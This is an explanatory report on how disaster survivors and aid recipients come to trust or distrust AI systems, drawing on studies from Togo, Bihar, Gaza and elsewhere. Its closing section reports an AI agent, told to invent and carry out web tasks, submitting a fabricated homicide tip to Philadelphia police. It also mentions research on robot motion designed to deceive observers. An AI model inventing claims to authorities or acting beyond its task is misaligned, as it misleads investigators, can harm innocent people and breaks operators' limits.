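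One man, 60-year-old Djidula, feared that people could be tracked through their phones, saying that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide". Privacy experts often raise the same concern, and it is reasonable, because a government that can use phone records to find the poor could also use them to find its opponents. In earlier interviews, some people were afraid because they mistakenly thought the records included the content of their calls.

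The researchers also read four invented scenarios to 13 of the villagers. All 13 approved of the government using phone records to give money to the poorest or to announce a programme at a convenient time, but objected to its using them to force poor people to work or to punish people who didn't practise a religion. Ten of the 13 doubted that the records would be accurate. Soka, a 40-year-old woman, pointed out that the money in someone's phone account may belong to somebody else. The method's error rates suggest that her caution was justified.

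The interviews probably understate suspicion of the government. Participants often assumed at first that the researchers worked for Novissi, which may have made them think of data as a route to aid. Many interviews took place in public, where people may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger. The study included only 32 people, so it can show which fears exist but not how common they are.

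### An offer on the phone after a hurricane

GiveDirectly has also used AI to decide where to offer cash in the United States. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, it used a Google tool to find areas with both storm damage and poverty. It then offered $1,000 to people there through Propel, an app many Americans use to check their food benefits.

An unexpected offer of $1,000 on a phone looks a lot like a scam, and fraud is common after disasters. Sending the offer through an app people already use gives them some reason to believe it, and because of the storm, it makes sense that someone would be giving money away. Both should reduce the phantom costs that people infer from an offer that seems too good. But the number of payments doesn't show how many people ignored the message because they thought it was fake, and finding that out would require asking people who never claimed the money.

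Another project could provide better evidence on timing. Rest of World reports that GiveDirectly planned a randomised trial for 2026 in flood-prone northern Bangladesh, covering more than 100,000 families and partly funded by Google's philanthropy. Some families would get about $85 before a flood, some would get it afterwards, some would get only a warning, and some would get neither money nor a warning. This design can separate the value of a warning from that of having money to act on it. Poor families sometimes ignore a warning because they can't afford to move their animals, and an agency could mistake that for distrust.

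### Flood alerts in Bihar

Google began forecasting floods around Patna, the capital of Bihar, in 2017, and by 2020 its alerts gave people up to 48 hours' notice, according to Fortune (2020). An early survey by Google and Yale found that 65 per cent of people who got a warning before the flood acted on it, for example by leaving or moving their belongings, according to a Google statement on PreventionWeb. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have acted anyway when they saw the river rise. Some people in Bihar distrusted technological warnings and preferred to hear from local leaders, according to techyes.

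People had other ways of judging the danger. Jagnani and Pande's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* describes Jogender Yadav, a villager who never received an alert and lost his entire crop in 2022. "The river herself tells us when she is coming," he said. His experience had once been a fair guide, but floods now reach nearby villages that used to stay dry.

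False alarms gave people a better reason to doubt the forecasts. Google's *Tracking our progress on flood forecasting* reports that about 80 per cent of the company's highest-risk warnings in one monsoon season proved correct, and says that the company could lose people's trust if the figure were low. About one in five of those warnings was therefore wrong. A family that has carried its grain to the roof because of a false alarm has some evidence against the next alert, but at 80 per cent accuracy, ignoring it would usually be a mistake.

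#### What local volunteers added

A more basic problem in Bihar is that most people never see phone alerts. A 2019 survey in flood-affected villages found that only about one in five people used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. The economists Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered a trial to test whether local volunteers could help. They randomly assigned 319 panchayats, local councils that each cover two to five villages, to two groups. In 159, Google's alerts went only to Android phones. In the other 160, trained, paid volunteers also passed on the warnings by loudspeaker, phone and text message, and from door to door.

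IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) gives early results for two flood seasons. IDinsight collected the 2023 data from 5,582 households.

| Difference where volunteers worked | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water arrived | 45% | 83% |
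| More likely to say they trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentages in the last row are relative increases, and IDinsight doesn't give the starting level, so the evidence that a human messenger makes people trust an AI forecast may be weaker than it looks. If, without volunteers, 10 per cent of households trusted the alerts completely, a 91 per cent increase would bring the figure to only about 19 per cent.

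Some of the increase in complete trust may also come from alerts reaching more people, since someone who has never received an alert is unlikely to say they trust alerts completely. If only people who had received one could give that answer, the volunteers would have raised complete trust among recipients by about 24 per cent in 2022 (1.56 ÷ 1.26) and 12 per cent in 2023 (1.91 ÷ 1.71), compared with 56 and 91 per cent overall.

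It isn't certain whether the question measured trust or perceived accuracy. On its page about the trial, J-PAL reports almost the same number for 2022, 57 per cent, but describes it as the increase in people who said their alerts were highly accurate. A person can think a forecast is accurate without trusting whoever sends it, or the reverse.

The evidence that volunteers changed what people did is more useful. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that in the first season, inland households with volunteers were 42.8 per cent more likely than those without to take protective action before a flood. IDinsight also reports that households with volunteers spent 35.5 per cent less on treating illness. These results are preliminary, and the registration listed the trial as running until July 2026.

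The trial can't show whether villagers trusted the algorithm or the volunteer neighbours who announced its forecast by loudspeaker, because it compares two ways of delivering the same forecast and has no group that got a forecast made by people. But the distinction may not matter much to a family on a flood plain. The volunteers brought the warning to people without smartphones and gave them somebody to ask about it.

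The Indian Red Cross runs a similar scheme. Its *Improving Flood early warning alert system* reports that volunteers passed on more than 90 alerts in Bihar and more than 40 in neighbouring Assam, and that community members and volunteers confirmed all of them as accurate. That would be a large improvement on 80 per cent. But this is the organisation's own account, and volunteers who have told their neighbours to move are not neutral judges of whether the warning was right.

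### Warnings and answers by message

AI forecasts reached people through WhatsApp during the floods that killed at least 37 people in South Africa in January 2026. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) describes a system that turned forecasts into plain-language summaries and sent them to people without requiring a special app. Weather agencies had already issued severe warnings, including rare ones at the highest level, but these often didn't reach people as timely advice they could use.

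This is the developers' account of their own system. It cites the popularity of WhatsApp, which 80 to 95 per cent of South African smartphone users open daily, as evidence of reach and trust. That popularity is good evidence of reach, but people also get rumours and fraud through WhatsApp, so their trust in the app doesn't extend to every message in it. It would help to know how many recipients believed the forecast and acted on it.

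*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) summarises decades of research on older warning systems, in which sending an alert rarely ensured that people protected themselves. People were more likely to act on a warning that was specific, credible and clear about their own situation. AI can help make warnings specific and clear by writing a separate message for each street or language, but credibility depends more on the sender's record.

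The same question is harder with chatbots, because people ask them about matters such as asylum claims, where a wrong answer can do lasting damage. The International Rescue Committee's Signpost service answers questions from refugees and other people in crises through social media and messaging apps. It has tested a language model that drafts replies for human moderators to check. Staff approval of these drafts is weak evidence of how users feel, because a moderator can judge whether a draft is correct and kind, but can't tell from it whether the person who asked will believe it, or would have asked knowing that a machine would write the reply.

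In *Community-in-the-loop*, McElhinney describes how refugees in Kakuma camp in Kenya gave early guidance on a framework for the safe use of AI in aid. They raised the issues of trust, accountability and who bears the consequences when a system fails. McElhinney leads CDAC Network, which is developing the framework with two partners, and warns that trust erodes quickly when people can't question an AI system's decisions. That is plausible given what happened with human responders, but the article doesn't measure it. The refugees were also advising on a framework rather than judging a service they had used.

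### Robots and drones at the scene

People who meet a machine in a disaster have much less time to form an opinion of it. In work published from 2009, the roboticists Cindy Bethel and Robin Murphy had 128 volunteers meet small tracked rescue robots in a confined space made to resemble a disaster site. Some robots moved in the usual way, and others in ways designed to seem gentler. The volunteers said they felt calmer with the gentler ones.

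This is an old result about movement, not AI, and none of the volunteers was hurt or trapped. It still suggests that frightened people read intentions into how a machine approaches, much as villagers in Guinea did with protective suits. But making a robot seem gentle does not make it safer, so people's calm around it doesn't show that they have judged it correctly.

Drones raise a different suspicion, that they are there to watch people. In April 2020, police in Westport, Connecticut, planned to test a "pandemic drone" whose maker said it could detect fevers and coughing from the air and check whether people were keeping their distance. Residents and civil liberties campaigners objected, and the police dropped the plan within days. The residents were right about the drone's purpose, which was to monitor people. Drones that carry blood or look for survivors also need cameras or fly similar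 routes, and people on the ground can't see what happens to the pictures.

### When people trust a machine too much

Besides suspicion, overtrust is also a problem. People overtrust a machine when they follow its guidance despite good reason to doubt it. The best-known evidence comes from *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

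A robot guided each volunteer to a room in an office building, and did this badly for half of them. Then smoke filled the hallway, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an exit the volunteers hadn't used before. All 26 followed it, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

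The result surprised the researchers, because in their earlier simulations people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The smoke and the alarm may have made the difference, since someone in a hurry has little time to weigh a robot's record. But the volunteers knew they were in a university study, even if the fire surprised them, and may have assumed nobody would let them come to harm. The sample was small and the robot is now a decade old. The experiment shows that overtrust can happen, but not how often it would happen in a real fire.

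Newer experiments with other tasks had similar results. In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to judge whether targets in a simulated drone strike were enemies or civilians. When a robot disagreed at random with a person's first answer, the person usually changed it. Domfeh and Dancy describe another study in which people saw incorrect AI predictions. People who had 10 seconds to decide rejected the prediction 48 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who had 25 seconds.

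Neither of these was an evacuation, so neither replicates Robinette's result. Together, though, they make it likely that time pressure matters a great deal. A family deciding over several days whether to accept cash can consult relatives and imagine hidden motives, while a person in a smoky corridor may follow the nearest machine that gives firm directions. An AI system could therefore face too much suspicion in a long emergency and too little in a short one, even from the same person.

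### What surveys say

Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, asked people from 25 African countries how much they would trust AI in different situations, including a government system to plan emergency responses before a cyclone, drought or flood. The 157 respondents generally trusted AI more for uses that seemed to involve data about the weather, industry or language than for those that involved data about people, such as hiring, lending or finding criminals.

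This fits the evidence from Togo and Bihar fairly well, since a cash programme needs data about its recipients and a flood forecast needs data about a river. But unlike typical disaster survivors, these respondents worked with AI, studied it or had some other professional interest in it, and about 90 per cent had a university degree. They may know more about what can go wrong, or have more reason to want AI to succeed. The survey also dates from 2023.

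Trust also varied with where people lived. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 trusted AI in medical care, compared with 16 of the 46 who worked elsewhere. The researchers suggest that a local doctor may be someone the patient has known for years, and that Africans abroad may have heard more about racial bias in medicine. Under either explanation, respondents seem to have judged the people and institutions around the AI as well as the software. One respondent described trust as believing that someone will do what is expected "and nothing more", which is close to what Djidula doubted about his phone.

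In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found a similar pattern across 251 studies of public attitudes. People accept AI more readily when they associate it with care, as in medicine, and are more sceptical when they associate it with control, as in policing. Emergency response often combines the two. A system that finds people who may have been exposed to Ebola, for example, looks like care to a doctor and like policing to a family that expects a quarantine. The review may be a poor guide to attitudes in the places with the most emergencies, because 28.3 per cent of its studies cover the United States and most of the others come from richer countries. Disaster response is also not among the main topics it lists.

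#### Trusting AI because people seem worse

Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, had 55 Colombian students choose whom to ask about each of 30 everyday questions, such as when the light bulb was invented or how to take revenge on someone. The students chose an adult 35 per cent of the time, AI 28 per cent, and a friend or classmate, a priest or a voice assistant for the rest. Students who trusted adults, peers and priests less were more likely to choose AI.

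The title overstates the findings. The study measured both kinds of trust at about the same time, so it can't show that distrust of people caused the trust in AI. The sample of 55 students was also small for the complex statistical models the researchers used, and no question involved an emergency. On average, the students rated AI below adults and peers and above only priests and voice assistants. They mostly preferred AI for facts and people for social and moral questions.

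The idea is still worth taking seriously for places such as North Kivu, where many people had good reason to distrust officials. A resident who thinks the health ministry lies might ask a chatbot about Ebola instead. That would help if the chatbot answers correctly, but if it doesn't, the resident already distrusts the people most likely to correct the mistake.

### Is a machine suspected more than a human stranger?

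None of these studies compares a machine with a human stranger doing the same job in the same emergency, so any answer relies on indirect evidence. On balance, people seem less likely to suspect an AI system of personal bad intent than a human stranger. Villagers in Togo did not expect a distant system to envy them or gossip about them. The car-sales experiment by Lebrun and colleagues also supports this. Some Ebola responders asked for sex in return for jobs, which a program can't do, although the people who control it can.

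An AI system is probably more likely than a stranger to raise two other suspicions. The first is that it is watching people. This worry arose over Djidula's phone and the Westport drone, and in the African survey people trusted AI less when it used personal data. It is often justified, because many of these systems cannot work without collecting data about people. The second is that the system will get their case wrong. Most of the villagers who heard the scenarios in Togo brought up accuracy, and they have good reason to worry about it when a programme misses 53 per cent of the people it is meant to reach.

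When a machine replaces the stranger, suspicion about whom the system serves moves to the machine's owner, as with the manager of the car dealership. People in Togo were relaxed about the use of phone records largely because they saw the government as a possible source of help. Many people around Beni saw their government as a threat during the Ebola outbreak of 2018. If it had scored them by their phone records, they would have had much more reason than the Togolese villagers to ask what else it would do with the list.

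## How can an AI system show whom it serves and what it will do?

If an aid agency scores households by their phone records, a promise never to give the list to the police doesn't show whom the system serves, because a government that wants the list for its police can make the same promise.

A useful signal must be hard for a hostile or self-interested system to send, and frightened people on the spot must be able to read it. Most current proposals meet only one of these requirements. Anyone can read a notice that a chatbot is a machine, but a fraudster can post the same notice. A woman deciding whether to leave home before a flood can't check a cryptographic credential, even though it is very hard to forge.

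### The right to know

The right to know is the principle that people should learn when they are dealing with an AI system or when one materially affects a decision about them. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), funded by the British government, turns this principle into procedures for aid agencies. It adds rights to understand how the system shapes a decision and to contest the result. According to *SAFE AI Framework* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues), the right to know also covers people who never use the system. For example, a refugee's records may pass through several agencies' software that she never sees.

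The SAFE AI Framework sorts systems into three tiers by risk. The lowest covers internal uses, such as summarising notes, and the highest covers anything that directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information. Before a system in the upper two tiers goes live, the agency should tell the people it affects what the system does and doesn't do, how to challenge a decision and who is accountable. This information goes on a "Transparency Card", along with the name, role and contact details of the person in charge. McElhinney and colleagues say a frontline worker should be able to share the card with someone during a routine visit.

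That standard deals with the second test but not the first. The framework is voluntary and each agency fills in its own card, so a careless or dishonest agency could produce a very reassuring one. Independent auditors are supposed to check the cards eventually, but CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, which describes the current (August 2026) version, still lists independent assurance as the next step.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. Companies must also mark AI-generated images, sound and text in a form that software can detect, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide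 turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties cover the first half of the right to know better than the second. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide their case, but the EU has postponed the rules for most such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration and access to essential services among the areas affected. Essential services include software that ranks emergency calls. For now, an asylum seeker in Europe must be told that the chatbot answering her questions is a machine, but not necessarily that another machine has scored her application. The Act does not protect a family in Ituri or Bihar whose own government runs the system.

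A hostile operator wants to hide whom its system works for, but has little reason to hide that the system is AI. A label that reads "AI assistant" doesn't show whom the system works for. The name and phone number on a Transparency Card are more useful, because a resident can call the number and ask others about the person named.

### Does disclosure raise or lower trust?

Disclosing AI use usually lowers trust, at least in the commercial and office settings where most researchers have tested it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI in their work. People who admitted using AI still lost less trust than people whom someone else exposed.

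*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which a Chinese financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that customers took for a person sold as well as experienced staff. When customers learned at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

Labels can also make people doubt true information. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an AI label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. If the same happens with flood warnings, honest labelling could lead some families to doubt a true warning and stay in danger.

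Disclosure has the opposite effect in some kinds of conversation. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had 239 people talk to an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to reveal personal things than those who believed a human operator controlled it. Villagers in Togo similarly said they preferred a distant system to a neighbour who might gossip.

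None of these participants was in an emergency, and in Schilke and Reimann's experiments people judged a person who used AI, not an AI system. Still, the results suggest that an agency should expect to lose some trust by disclosing that it uses AI. That isn't a good reason to hide it. Google's highest-risk flood warnings were wrong about one time in five in one season, so a family is right to doubt them a little. An agency that hides its use of AI also risks losing more trust later if people find out, as Schilke and Reimann's finding on exposure suggests. It is probably better to put the AI label next to information that helps people decide, such as how often earlier warnings were right and which local person to ask.

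### A Red Cross for computers

A pilot can see from a red cross on a hospital roof that the law of war protects the building, but the cross doesn't identify the hospital's computers to a military hacker. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is therefore developing a digital version of its emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, two of its advisers, stress that the digital emblem is not a security tool and cannot block an attack on a marked server.

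ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organisation chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem after nearly four years of consultation. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out how it works. For a hospital, the steps are:

1. The hospital creates two linked cryptographic keys. It signs statements with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key.
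2. It ties the public key to its web address through a security certificate, which goes into public logs. After that the hospital can't deny that the key is its own.
3. An authority, such as a government or a humanitarian organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may use the emblem. The authority can limit the endorsement to certain network addresses and set a maximum lifetime for each emblem.
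4. The hospital signs the emblem, which lists the protected addresses and the dates on which it starts and expires.
5. A military hacker who has picked out a target looks up whether it carries an emblem. The standard now in preparation would use the domain name system, the internet's address book, for this.
6. The hacker's software checks the signature on the emblem, then the hospital's claim to the key, then the endorsement. It grades the result on a scale of eight, from an unsigned emblem to one with an endorsement that the hacker's side trusts.

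One requirement in *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) is that a hospital can't detect when someone checks for its emblem. Otherwise a check would warn the hospital of a possible attack, and no army would look for the emblem before attacking. Another is that the hospital can remove the emblem without leaving a trace, because in some wars the mark could attract attackers.

Standardisation is still at an early stage. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, began work in July 2025. According to the IETF announcement, the group must finish documents on the requirements, the overall architecture and the protocol, in that order. Its last call for comments on the requirements was due in November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026. That month, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* listed the technical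 design only as an individual proposal.

The ICRC opened a second phase of the digital emblem project, which includes testing, on 9 July 2026. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, has a planned report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, with a target date of January 2028. After that, states would still have to write the emblem into the law of war. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that "time will tell" whether the emblem will protect anyone when so many fighters ignore that law. Gisel added that people may have had the same doubt about the original emblem in 1864, and that marked ambulances turned out to be safer.

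Criminals would find the digital emblem very hard to forge, but a government could misuse it more easily. States are among the authorities that endorse users, so a state could endorse a front organisation. Ordinary people can't read the emblem, and Fainchtein and colleagues expect that armed forces will typically do the checking.

The emblem would also suit few of the AI systems that aid agencies now use, because it can mark only services used solely for protected purposes. An agency's chatbot probably wouldn't qualify if it runs on a commercial company's servers that banks or armies also use.

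### IDs for AI agents

The emblem marks a server, but an AI agent needs identification each time it acts, because a health ministry may use a model in one conversation and a fraudster may use the same model in the next. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information linked to its ID, such as safety test results.

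*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on whom an agent works for. It extends the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A warehouse that gets an order for 500 doses of vaccine could then check that the order came from the health ministry's agent and that the ministry lets this agent order vaccine.

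Agent IDs and the digital emblem both rely on signatures that trace back to an organisation someone trusts. The emblem helps a soldier decide whether to leave something alone, while an agent ID helps the recipient of a message decide whether to act on it. Unlike agent IDs, the emblem also builds on a symbol that people have known for more than 160 years, and misusing that symbol to kill or wound is a war crime.

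A valid ID proves who sent an agent and what it is allowed to do, but not what the sender really wants, which is often the first thing people ask in an emergency. The CIA's vaccination drive in Abbottabad used real nurses, so checking their credentials would not have revealed the drive's purpose.

An AI system's ID would help residents more if they could check it through someone they already know. For example, a warning could carry a short code, and a community radio station or clinic could confirm by phone that the warning came from the flood service. Fraudsters would copy the code within hours, so the station or clinic would need to confirm the content of the message as well as the code.

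### Movement that reveals a destination

People who meet a robot or drone usually see it move before they learn anything else about it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out by watching.

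Their measure of legibility is an average over time of the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal:

*legibility = sum of [weight(t) × P(true goal, given the path so far)] ÷ sum of weights*

The weight is T − t, where T is the trip's total duration and t is the time since the start. Early moments count for more because residents need to know the destination before the robot arrives. To find the probability, the model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently, so a goal becomes less likely if the path would be a wasteful way to reach it.

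Suppose a delivery robot starts from a gate. A clinic is 200 metres ahead and 150 metres to the left, and an army post is 200 metres ahead and 150 metres to the right. The robot is going to the clinic, but residents at first think the two places equally likely. If distance is the only cost, the probability they assign to the clinic is:

*P(clinic) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)*

Here *d* is how much farther the robot is from the post than from the clinic, in hundreds of metres. After one minute on the straight route, the robot is 188 metres from the clinic and 240 metres from the post, so *d* is about 0.53 and the probability is 0.63. The table compares three four-minute routes.

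| Minute | Weight | Straight to the clinic (250 m) | Left, then ahead (350 m) | Ahead, then left (350 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| **Legibility** | | **0.72** | **0.80** | **0.55** |

For the straight route, the legibility is (3 × 0.63 + 2 × 0.77 + 1 × 0.89) ÷ 6 = 0.72. The table omits the start, when every route gives 0.50, and the arrival, which has a weight of zero.

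Turning left first is more legible than taking the shortest route, because the robot moves away from the army post at once and residents become fairly sure of its destination sooner. But the robot travels 40 per cent farther, which matters if it is carrying blood. The third route is just as long as the left-turn route, yet it leaves residents unsure for more than half the trip. Exaggeration also has limits. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that their model stops matching people's judgements when a robot strays too far from an efficient path.

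Frightened people can read this signal without a phone, a common language or any training, but a hostile robot can send it too. *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) used similar mathematics to design paths that make observers infer the wrong goal.

Even when a machine's movements are not misleading, they show people where it is going but not why. A drone that is clearly flying to a clinic may be bringing medicine or photographing the patients. Legible motion is therefore most useful where people already accept the operator and only need to know whether the machine is coming towards them.

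### Who benefits from a log?

An operator can also keep a record of everything its system does. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* describes a disaster-warning system called *Climate RADAR*. City staff who tried it wanted to know who would be responsible if an AI recommendation was wrong. The pilot logged every recommendation with the time, model version and data sources. Staff then gave the system an average trust rating of 4.4 out of 5.

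We can learn little about residents from that rating. A log protects an official who has to explain a decision afterwards, because it records what the official knew and when. A resident who gets a flood alert wants to know whether to leave the house, and will probably never see the log.

It is also unclear whose trust the figure measures. The paper attributes the 4.4 to municipal staff in one place, but elsewhere reports 4.41 for 52 participants in a user study, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary method. Both figures cover only short-term trust, and neither comes from comparing the same system with and without a log.

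The pilot has better evidence on what helped people outside the office. With the first version of the system, 78 per cent of all participants took the recommended action within 15 minutes, but only 63 per cent of older people and 66 per cent of recent migrants did. Many had trouble with unfamiliar terms or couldn't work out where the shelters were. After the developer added simpler words, pictograms and step-by-step directions, the figures rose to 75 per cent for older people and 77 per cent for recent migrants.

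A log makes some kinds of dishonesty harder, but only if the operator can't secretly change it. A hostile operator could keep a false log as easily as no log, but would find it much harder to send a copy of each entry to a university or local court as the entry is made. Residents could also benefit if each message had a reference number that a local office could look up for them.

### A notified convoy in Gaza

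An honest, clear signal can still fail to reach the person who needs it. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had given the Israeli military its plans in advance and had marked the cars' roofs with its logo.

The Israeli military published the results of its own inquiry four days later. Soldiers had seen what they took to be a gunman on one of the aid trucks the cars were escorting. After the trucks unloaded at a warehouse, a commander wrongly assumed that gunmen had got into the cars. The drone's camera couldn't show the logos in the dark, and the officers who ordered the strikes either didn't have the convoy's plan or hadn't read it. The inquiry also found that the second and third strikes seriously violated the army's procedures. The army dismissed two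 officers.

World Central Kitchen replied that the military could not credibly investigate its own failure and asked for an independent inquiry. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the case for the Australian government because one of the dead was Australian. He concluded that the military had not knowingly attacked the charity and that armed local guards with the convoy had probably added to the confusion.

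The charity's plan had to pass from its staff to the military's liaison office, then to the officers in charge of the area, and then to the people watching the drone's screen, but communication failed somewhere along the way. A similar failure affected the Chinese Red Cross convoy in Myanmar a year later. A deputy foreign minister had the trucks' licence plate numbers, but the soldiers on the road apparently did not.

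AI agents could make this problem worse. An agent can file a movement plan with twenty offices in a second and get twenty automatic receipts, which show only that the offices' computers received it. Staff who see the receipts may believe the route is safe. A better rule would be to hold the convoy until a person in the unit that controls the road has confirmed the plan in words that show they have read it.

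A notification has to pass through a chain of offices, and it gives a hostile army the convoy's route. The digital emblem avoids the chain because the person about to attack looks it up directly. But in its present form it would mark networked services rather than cars, and it depends on the attacker checking for it.

### Substitutes for a neighbour's scrutiny

Liberia's canvassers were credible partly because neighbours could watch how they lived and punish them if they lied. Neighbours cannot do this with an AI system, which has no home among them and no standing in the community to lose. It also answers each person privately, so neighbours may never discover that it told them different things. And an update can change its behaviour overnight, so a year of good conduct is weaker evidence of future conduct than it would be for a person.

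People can still watch and punish whoever stands behind the machine. The table compares five ways of making that possible.

| Substitute | What it would cost a hostile operator | Can residents check it themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| A named local guarantor | It must deceive or pay someone the neighbours know | Yes |
| A liable operator | Money, if a court can reach it | Rarely |
| Outside audit | The risk of exposure | No, they must trust the auditor |
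| Limits built into the system | The abilities it wanted | Only physical limits |
| A local power to switch it off | Control over its own operation | Yes, by using it |

A local guarantor comes closest to what worked in Monrovia. The paid volunteers who pass on Google's flood alerts in Bihar already do part of this job, since villagers know where to find them. Naming a manager in the capital on a Transparency Card is less useful than naming someone local. But a guarantor can vouch only for what she knows, and she takes the blame for errors she didn't make. Putting a volunteer's name on a system would be unfair, and perhaps dangerous, unless she can see its records and stop it when it goes wrong.

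Legal liability gives an organisation with money at stake a reason to prevent harm. A company that faces a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover, for example, has a strong reason to test its chatbot. But disaster survivors seldom have a lawyer, and some responders cannot be sued. The UN used its legal immunity to reject claims from Haiti's cholera victims, and it could presumably do the same if one of its AI systems cut families off from food. An operator could make its liability more visible by depositing money with a local body that both sides trust, to compensate people whom the system harms. The deposit would be a costly signal in the strict sense, because an operator that expected to do harm would expect to lose it.

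An audit can find things that no resident could, such as a data feed to the police. McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to include in their supplier contracts a right to audit that lasts through the system's working life and beyond. They also recommend spot checks after an assessment, because AI systems can perform better in controlled tests than in real use and suppliers have an incentive to look good while being assessed. But people also have to trust the auditor, and a report commissioned by a government won't reassure those who fear that government.

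Built-in limits can be very convincing, because the same limit may barely hinder an honest operator but stop a hostile one. A drone without a camera can still carry blood along a fixed route, but it can't spy on the people below. However, people need to see the limit for themselves. A villager can see that a drone on the ground has no lens, but can't inspect the code that deletes phone records after 30 days.

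*Climate RADAR* has several software limits of this kind. It sends its first message to at most a fifth of the people at risk in the first two minutes, withdraws a mistaken warning within three minutes, and needs a human's approval for citywide sirens. These are sensible protections against error, but they do little to show good intent, since residents would have to take the developer's word for them. The limit on the first message can also do harm, because if the warning is correct, at least four fifths of the people at risk wait two minutes for it.

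Giving residents the power to switch the system off passes both tests better than the other substitutes. An operator with a hidden purpose would be reluctant to accept this, and residents can check that the switch works by using it. McElhinney and colleagues include a right of veto for communities in their framework, but they admit that aid agencies rarely give communities a real say in building, running or stopping a system. Refugees in Kakuma camp told them that organisations had consulted people before and then ignored their views.

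The switch has two serious weaknesses. Whoever holds it can misuse it, as a politician in Homa Bay might have done after failing to become the face of GiveDirectly's programme. A militia could also seize it and demand payment. Several people from different parts of the community should therefore control it jointly, though this makes it slower to use. The other weakness is that switching a system off doesn't take back the data it has already collected. People in Togo could have shut down the scoring of phone records in an afternoon, but the phone companies would still have had them.

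The evidence that accountability builds trust comes from human canvassers and clinics, so ranking these substitutes for use with machines is a matter of judgement. A reasonable minimum for a system that deals directly with people in an emergency is a local guarantor who can see its records and pause it. Audits should back her up because she can't find a hidden data feed, and liability rules should ensure that she doesn't have to pay for the damage. For a machine that people meet in person, visible physical limits are the first priority, because someone who sees a drone overhead has no time to look for a guarantor.

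## When should an AI system hold back, and what if people refuse it?

A local guarantor can pause an AI system only if someone notices that it has gone wrong. On 18 July 2026 an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the company testing it didn't find out for ten weeks.

### The Philadelphia tip

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model and was meant to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form.

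Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote to police, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. It also asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

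The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records. It had never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it's unclear whether a filter flagged something odd or the police were just lucky. A tip with a plausible name and phone number might have reached a detective.

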